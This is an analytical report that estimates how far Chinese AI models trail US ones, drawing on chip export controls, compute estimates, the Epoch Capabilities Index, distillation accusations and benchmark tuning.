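The US first restricted sales of the A100 and similar chips to China in October 2022, using limits on both speed and network bandwidth. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but nearly the same arithmetic speed. Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them before the US restricted those chips too, a year later. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers about 1.5 million H20s, which have roughly 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but fast memory, until April 2025. When ChinaTalk made its count, it was unclear whether regulators would allow orders for the much stronger H200. Those orders could change the totals a lot. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on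 Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

The controls on chip sales did not cover renting, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy an Nvidia chip could use one in Singapore or Malaysia over the internet. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a company is renting out chips or smuggling them, as with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents Nvidia computing to Chinese customers. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) reports that investigators have looked into whether Megaspeed's chips ended up in China, which the company denies. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported a forecast that China's remote access to foreign compute would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of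 2027.

That forecast may already be out of date. On November 16 the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop restricted users from getting around the controls by renting chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The rule treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export, so Chinese companies need a license to rent large blocks of them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires licenses for chip sales to five more countries. Companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or cut off access. SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion of delayed or canceled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

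No source reports where ByteDance is training its very large model. If the company rents the chips abroad, a six-month run that began in early August would end just before the deadline, but a restarted run would end after it.

### Pre-training on Chinese chips

Chinese developers have completed large pre-training runs without Nvidia chips. The best-documented run produced LongCat-2.0, a model from the food-delivery company Meituan, which reported using more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active on average, and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the same as for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

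Meituan didn't name the chip, but said it had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham points out that this rules out Huawei's newer chips and suggests the Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or something similar. He estimates that the training run took 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. Each chip would have averaged about 69 trillion useful operations per second, a fifth of what DeepSeek got from an H800 when it trained V3.

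A count of 50,000 chips can therefore be misleading, because if they were 910Bs, the cluster had the computing capacity of only about 17,000 H100s. Meituan has not published the run's duration or utilization, so Cunningham assumed 30 percent utilization and estimated the share of time lost to failures. He finds the account technically feasible. Meituan says the run finished without going back to an earlier saved version.

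ByteDance's example, the Seed-OSS models, shows less about its capacity, because Yicai Global doesn't report which Chinese chips the company used or how many. The evidence for DeepSeek is weaker still. DeepSeek did some of V4's training on Huawei chips, according to a Reuters report that Cunningham cites, but this may have been post-training, which mostly consists of generating and scoring answers and suits Huawei's hardware better than pre-training does.

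Cunningham estimates that a cluster of 50,000 Huawei 950DTs would take about 49 days (with a range of 33 to 146) to pre-train a model on the scale of Kimi K3, which he puts at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could in theory do it in about five days. For the larger amount of compute that ByteDance's model likely requires, the Huawei cluster would need roughly 80 to 245 days, which overlaps with the reported "three to six months". But Huawei didn't plan to ship the 950DT until the last quarter of 2026, so ByteDance can't have started with it in the summer and must have used Nvidia chips or older or less suitable Chinese ones.

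### How much of the capacity goes into one run

A large fleet doesn't imply a large model. Suppose OpenAI had put its entire fleet of late 2025 into a single run at 35 percent utilization. It would have performed

1.74 million × 989 trillion × 0.35 ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second,

and reached 10²⁶ FLOP in about 46 hours. A cluster of 50,000 H100s would need 67 days. OpenAI would never do this, because its chips are spread over many sites and about half of them are busy with customers. But the calculation explains how a company with a small fraction of OpenAI's capacity can train a model with as much compute as some of OpenAI's. It needs to concentrate its chips and wait.

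The final training run is also a small part of the work of developing a model. Denain and Wu found its share at three companies, and the table converts those shares into dollars. Their spending figures come from earlier Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI and from stock-market filings for MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
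|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

OpenAI spent 15 to 18 times as much as the two Chinese companies on final training runs, and 24 to 41 times as much on everything else. Comparing only finished models would not show the second, larger gap.

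The shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent. In theory, a company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments because it can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to settle the question.

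The shares can still give a rough estimate of how many chips a developer needs to produce a large model. At 35 percent utilization, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 9,200 H100s working for a full year. If that run uses 9.6 percent of the developer's research computing, as at OpenAI, all of the research together needs about 95,000 H100s for a year. With MiniMax's share, it needs about 41,000. A developer with 50,000 chips for research could train one such model a year, but only by experimenting much less than OpenAI does. Half of OpenAI's late-2025 fleet could support nine such models a year.

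RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any individual training run. ByteDance can probably find enough chips for one very large run. It is less likely to have enough to test the design properly at smaller scales, train the model, keep Doubao running and still have a cluster free if the result is disappointing.

If a developer with 50,000 H100s learns at the end of a 67-day training run that its data mix was wrong, it can release a weaker model or start again and finish more than four months after it first began. With half of its late-2025 fleet, OpenAI could have trained 17 versions of the same model at the same time and kept the best one.

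## Turning differences in compute into a lead measured in months

Chinese models have trailed the best US models on benchmarks by an average of seven months since 2023, but some of them are more than two years behind in training compute. Both figures come from public data, and they differ because compute is only one of the things that make a model better.

### Dating the capability gap

A single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability. Early models fail nearly all the hard questions and recent ones answer nearly all the easy ones, so no one test can compare GPT-4 with Kimi K3. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many tests, using a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, and then look for the values that best reproduce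 the known results:

score = σ(*a* × (*C* − *D*)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The fit can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, because other models were run on both. The original fit used 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The best US models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

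Epoch AI measures the gap by taking the best Chinese model available on each day and calculating how long ago the leading US model was last no better. Scores within one point count as equal. Up to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until a Chinese model passed it in May 2024.

In newer scores, which Epoch AI downloaded on September 1, 2026, Kimi K3 has 157.3 points, with a 90 percent interval of 154.7 to 159.7. The first US model to exceed that score was GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), which OpenAI released on March 5. Kimi K3 came out on July 16, so it was 4.4 months behind.

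Epoch AI seems to have counted its published minimum of four months from a slightly different starting point, the release of the last leading US model that the Chinese model matched. DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, four months after o1-mini, the last one it matched, but only a month after OpenAI's o1, which scored higher. By Epoch's apparent method, K3 was 5.3 months behind. The table applies both counts to five Chinese models, each of which was the country's best when it came out.

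| Chinese model | Release | ECI | Months since the US lead passed its score | Months since the last leading US model it matched | Points behind the US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 8.2 |
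| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 5.2 |

The first count hardly changes over these eight months, while the second falls by about 30 percent from its peak. Neither change is large compared with the uncertainty. Using the two ends of K3's interval would put the first count at 2.8 or 5.3 months.

All of these figures also measure the gap on the day each model was released, when it is smallest. The gap then grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. K3 was still the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data on September 1, when its gap had reached 5.9 months on the first count and 6.8 on the second. Epoch AI's seven-month average covers all days, not just release days, so comparing K3's 4.4 months with it overstates the improvement.

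For the US models of autumn 2026, the best available comparison is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 tied for first place with 53 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 47. By December 8, Fable 5.2 had 65 points and US companies held the first ten places, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47. If Artificial Analysis did not change the index between September and December, MiniMax-M4 was level with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released five months earlier.

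### Converting a compute ratio into years

Compute gaps can be expressed as time too. If frontier training compute grows by a constant factor each year, then

years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth).

DeepSeek V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶, about 50 times as much. If compute grows fivefold a year, that ratio equals a gap of 2.4 years (log 50 ÷ log 5). Growth of fourfold or sixfold a year, the ends of Epoch AI's interval, would make the gap 2.8 or 2.2 years. The uncertainty about Grok 4's compute affects the result much more. Epoch AI labels its estimate "speculative", and the range that label stands for would put the gap anywhere from four months to 4.6 years.

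The two compute figures also cover different work. V4-Pro's covers only pre-training, while Grok 4's includes reinforcement learning, which may have used as much compute as pre-training. If half of Grok 4's compute went to pre-training, the ratio falls to 26 and the gap to 2.0 years.

Grok 4 is also a poor stand-in for US developers in general. It has the largest published compute estimate, but GPT-5 scored higher a month later with about an eighth of the compute. The table shows how much the choice of US model matters. Its figure for K3, 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assumes 30 trillion training tokens.

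| Comparison | Compute ratio | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro and Grok 4 | 50 | 2.4 |
| V4-Pro and half of Grok 4 | 26 | 2.0 |
| V4-Pro and GPT-5 | 7 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K3 and Grok 4 | 26 | 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 and half of Grok 4 | 13 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 and GPT-5 | 3.5 | 0.8 |

With the lowest and highest assumptions about K3's training data, its gap to Grok 4 would be 2.4 or 1.7 years.

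These conversions ignore release dates, and including them puts the Chinese models even further behind. V4-Pro came out nine and a half months after Grok 4, but a run of its size would have been at the frontier 2.4 years before Grok 4, in early 2023. DeepSeek therefore reached that scale more than three years after the frontier did. GPT-4, released in March 2023, is estimated to have used about twice as much compute as V4-Pro and close to the same amount as K3.

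Yet K3 scores 31 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI, and V4-Pro (149.2) scores slightly higher than Grok 4 (146.9). So in the pair of models 2.4 years apart, the Chinese model is, if anything, better.

### How much better algorithms explain

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues first estimated the rate from Meta's Llama models. Models within one Llama generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute, so comparing their scores shows how much extra compute improves performance. Any improvement in newer models beyond that must come from something else. By this method, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The estimate depends heavily on the generation. The first two give fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, a figure Ho and colleagues themselves distrust. Their full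 range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the core algorithms have improved much more slowly, by less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He attributes the rest to better data, distillation and adjustments to particular hardware, which can yield only limited gains. One of his examples is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a factor of 600. He guesses that this reflects sixfold cheaper hardware, fivefold better algorithms, 2.5-fold better optimization and eightfold better data, but writes that he is no expert on the subject.

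The disagreement is partly about what counts as an algorithmic improvement. The sixfold figure covers anything that raises scores without adding compute to the final run, including better data. For estimating a lead in months, the total improvement matters more than its sources, unless Chinese developers lack access to one of them. Data may be one such source, since ByteDance's managers name it as a main weakness.

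Byrnes also points out that some improvements help large runs more than small ones. The main example is the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A developer with less compute gains less from such improvements.

Efficiency gains shorten the lead that a given compute ratio represents, because the frontier advances through better methods as well as more compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, the frontier advances as if compute alone were growing thirtyfold. A 50-fold difference in compute then equals a lead of log 50 ÷ log 30 years, or about 14 months. This assumes that developers in both countries have equally good methods at any given time.

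| Yearly efficiency gain | Ratio of 50 (V4-Pro and Grok 4) | Ratio of 26 (Kimi K3 and Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 months | 24 months |
| 1.3-fold | 25 months | 21 months |
| 3-fold | 17 months | 14 months |
| 6-fold | 14 months | 12 months |
| 50-fold | 9 months | 7 months |

Under the middle estimates, better algorithms remove about half of the apparent compute lead. The remaining gap of 12 to 17 months is two to three times the gap in ECI scores, so either something else must be helping the Chinese models or the estimated compute ratio is too high.

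Comparing V4-Pro with Grok 4 suggests that the compute ratio is part of the problem. For efficiency gains alone to explain how V4-Pro overtook Grok 4, methods would have had to become 50 times more efficient in nine and a half months. At a rate of sixfold a year, they would have improved only about fourfold in that time, and even at fiftyfold a year, only about 22-fold. More likely, xAI used its compute inefficiently, or Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's compute is too high.

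The 2.5-fold gain that Moonshot AI claims for K3 is modest by comparison. K2 came out in July 2025 and K3 a year later, so the gain is slightly below the threefold yearly rate that Epoch AI has used elsewhere. It equals about seven months of growth in frontier compute, but it narrows the gap only if US developers did not make similar gains in the same year. The 2.5-fold figure also excludes post-training, which can improve a model considerably. The reasoning version of K2 scored 5.5 ECI points more than the original, with an estimated 40 percent more compute.

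A shortage of compute may have encouraged this kind of work. Moonshot AI's president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum that the company could not simply scale up compute and had to concentrate on research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026). Some of the results are original. In the December talk that Wang published, Zhu Wenjia said that ByteDance proposed a way to widen the flow of information between a model's layers in late 2024, and that DeepSeek developed the idea further for V4.

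### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else spent on the original model. The new model's total doesn't include that compute, so distillation could explain part of the difference between the two gaps.

During 2026 Anthropic accused MiniMax, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba of distilling its Claude models, according to an August opinion column in TMTPost. OpenAI has made similar accusations. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that both companies say Chinese laboratories sent their models large numbers of queries to collect advanced reasoning. In April the White House said this was happening on an "industrial scale". The Chinese government called the accusations baseless.

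Neither article includes a reply from any of the four companies or gives the number of tokens they allegedly collected. Zhu said a few trillion tokens of distilled data would be enough to improve a model quickly. Three trillion tokens would cost $45 million at Moonshot AI's own price for K3, $15 per million output tokens, and the seller would probably notice. A smaller, well-chosen set would be cheaper and easier to hide, but nobody outside the companies knows how much it would help.

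Researchers who commented on K3 doubted that distillation was the main reason for its success. Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind wrote that its results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a US think tank, gave more credit to the talent and resources behind the model. She also compared distillation to teaching students to pass a test, which can produce great scores without the same understanding.

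ByteDance is not on TMTPost's list of companies that Anthropic accused, and it says it does not distill. In late July its co-founder Zhang Yiming told about 2,000 Seed researchers not to use other people's outputs to gain a temporary place in the rankings. The column reports that Seed had debated distilling at least three times, most recently after K3's release, and that Zhang rejected it each time. He thinks a company that distills can approach its rivals but never pass them.

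In December, Zhu gave a practical reason besides the difficulty of judging one's own pre-training. He expects models to do more of their reasoning in internal numerical values rather than readable text, which would leave less for others to copy.

There may be less principled reasons too. The column says avoiding distillation protects a company from US sanctions, although ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, denied that outside pressure had decided the matter. The column also suggests that Anthropic may have left ByteDance alone because ByteDance's language models were too weak to worry about.

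ByteDance's results are the closest thing to a test of how much distillation matters. In August its language model ranked 21st globally, while Moonshot AI's K3 ranked second and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max fourth, even though ByteDance has far more money than Moonshot. If the accusations against Moonshot and Alibaba are true, this gap is consistent with a large benefit from distillation. But Zhu also blamed poorer data and a late start on reasoning models, so the effect of distillation can't be isolated from the ranking.

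### Following a known path

A company that comes second knows which ideas work and can skip many of the failed experiments. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis study, describe a cycle in which one laboratory finds a new approach and jumps ahead, and the others work out what it did and catch up. They divide recent history into three eras and find that the time open-weight models need to match an era's first closed model has halved each time:

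- GPT-3.5 Turbo kept its lead until Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model came out in July 2024.
- OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, kept its lead over open models for 8.5 months.
- Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of agents, lost its lead to Kimi K2.6 after 4.8 months.

The last figure is close to the one for K2.6 in the ECI table, though the tests were different. But three eras are very little evidence of a trend, and the result depends on which models open each era. For example, GPT-5.2, a rival of Opus 4.5, stayed ahead for six months.

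The ratios of 50 and 26 compare final training runs. Skipping experiments reduces a follower's total compute, but it explains less of the difference between final runs, because a developer that already knows the training recipe still has to train its model on a large amount of data.

### Tuning to benchmarks

A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test, which improves the model's score more than its general ability. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US ones are closed, the ECI may understate the gap between the countries.

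If tuning matters, Chinese models should do worse on questions that developers can't see. The new version of the Artificial Analysis index gives non-public questions 60 percent of the weight, and Huxiu cites this as one reason Chinese models fell behind on it. But the new version also gives complex agent tasks 55 percent of the weight. A real weakness in those tasks would have had the same effect, so the drop doesn't show that tuning was the cause.

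K3's results are very uneven. It took first place in a test of website programming in which people vote for the better result, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. But it solved only about 39 percent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close to 90 percent, according to The Decoder. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot AI published itself, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

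People who use both kinds of model report a difference that the scores don't measure. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 might beat Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the software around it. Moonshot AI concedes a "noticeable gap in user experience" with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Tuning therefore probably accounts for some of the difference between the two gaps, but nobody has converted its effect into months.

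### Models that US companies have not released

The ECI dates models by release, which may come long after a company finishes them. GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable 5. Kimi K2.6 came out two months after Opus 4.6 and scored slightly higher on the Artificial Analysis index. However, one participant in the forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* puts the true gap at about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos when K2.6 came out.

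The same correction is smaller for K3. If US models first passed K3's level in mid-February rather than on March 5, the gap grows from 4.4 to 5.0 months. If OpenAI had also waited 114 days before releasing GPT-5.4 Pro, the gap would be about eight months, minus however long Moonshot AI took to release K3. That would still be shorter than the 12 to 14 months that K3's compute suggests under middle estimates of efficiency gains.

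### Closing, steady or widening

K3's release persuaded many observers that the gap was closing. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" the US lead. In the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert more cautiously estimated that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the gap at a couple of weeks in its headline, and says that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI".

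Very short gaps usually come from comparing a Chinese model with a US model that was not in the lead. K3 has about the same ECI score as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which came out seven weeks earlier. But OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro in April.

The UK's AI Security Institute provides better evidence that the gap is closing. According to NDTV, the institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The models it named, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, came out before K3, so the finding does not depend on that one exceptional release.

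Some claims that the gap is closing use percentages. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference in performance at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 percent in October. Such figures shrink when a test becomes too easy, because both countries' models approach the maximum score. In the December results from Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model was 28 percent below the best US one.

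The case for a steady gap rests on longer series. From the start of December 2025 to mid-July 2026, the best Chinese ECI score rose by 10.9 points and the best US score by 9.4, a small difference given the error margins. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open-weight models from any country were four months behind in early 2026, up from three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis. This slight widening came just before K3.

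Some of the evidence for a widening gap comes from managers at ByteDance. In August, Liang told employees that the company's language models had fallen somewhat further behind the leading foreign ones. In December, Zhu said that the gap to the frontier laboratories was still rather large and that he hoped to catch up soon, but he didn't say the gap was growing. Both know ByteDance's internal results, which gives their statements weight. But ByteDance was well behind Moonshot AI and Alibaba, so their remarks about it aren't enough to establish how China's best models compare with foreign ones.

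The most recent index scores also suggest that China as a whole is falling further behind. On the new version of the Artificial Analysis index, the best US score rose by seven points in a little over a month and the best Chinese score rose by one, which widened the difference from 12 to 18 points. In January the difference was four points, but on an older version of the index. China's price advantage has also shrunk. GLM-5.4 scored 42 at a cost of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap at up to nine months and blamed export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

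On this evidence, the gap probably narrowed until July and has widened since. The widening is recent enough that one strong Chinese release could reverse it, as K3 did in the summer.

### What a ByteDance model as large as Mythos would show

If ByteDance released a model with 8 trillion parameters, the industry guess for the size of Mythos 5, the release would prove that a Chinese company could gather enough chips for such a model and keep them working together for months. Under the most likely assumptions about active parameters and data, pre-training the model would take about 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. That would put it 1.0 to 1.7 years behind Grok 4 in compute, compared with 2.4 years for V4-Pro.

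ByteDance's model could match Mythos 5 in parameters with a tenth to a thirtieth of the training compute, if Ryan Greenblatt's guess of around 10²⁷ FLOP for the earlier Mythos Preview is right and Mythos 5 took at least as much.

Its benchmark scores would be more informative than its size. ByteDance says it does not distill, so a score well above K3's would show that a Chinese developer can get close to the frontier without copying answers from US models. A disappointing score would be harder to interpret, because poor data, too little compute or the lack of distillation could each explain it.

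The release date would matter as much as the score. Epoch AI's trend puts the best US model at about 170 ECI points at the start of 2027, nearly 13 more than K3. If ByteDance released a model in February 2027 that exactly matched Fable 5, it would be eight months behind counted from Fable 5's release, about five months behind counted from September, when newer US models overtook Fable 5, and a year behind counted from the assumed end of Mythos's training.
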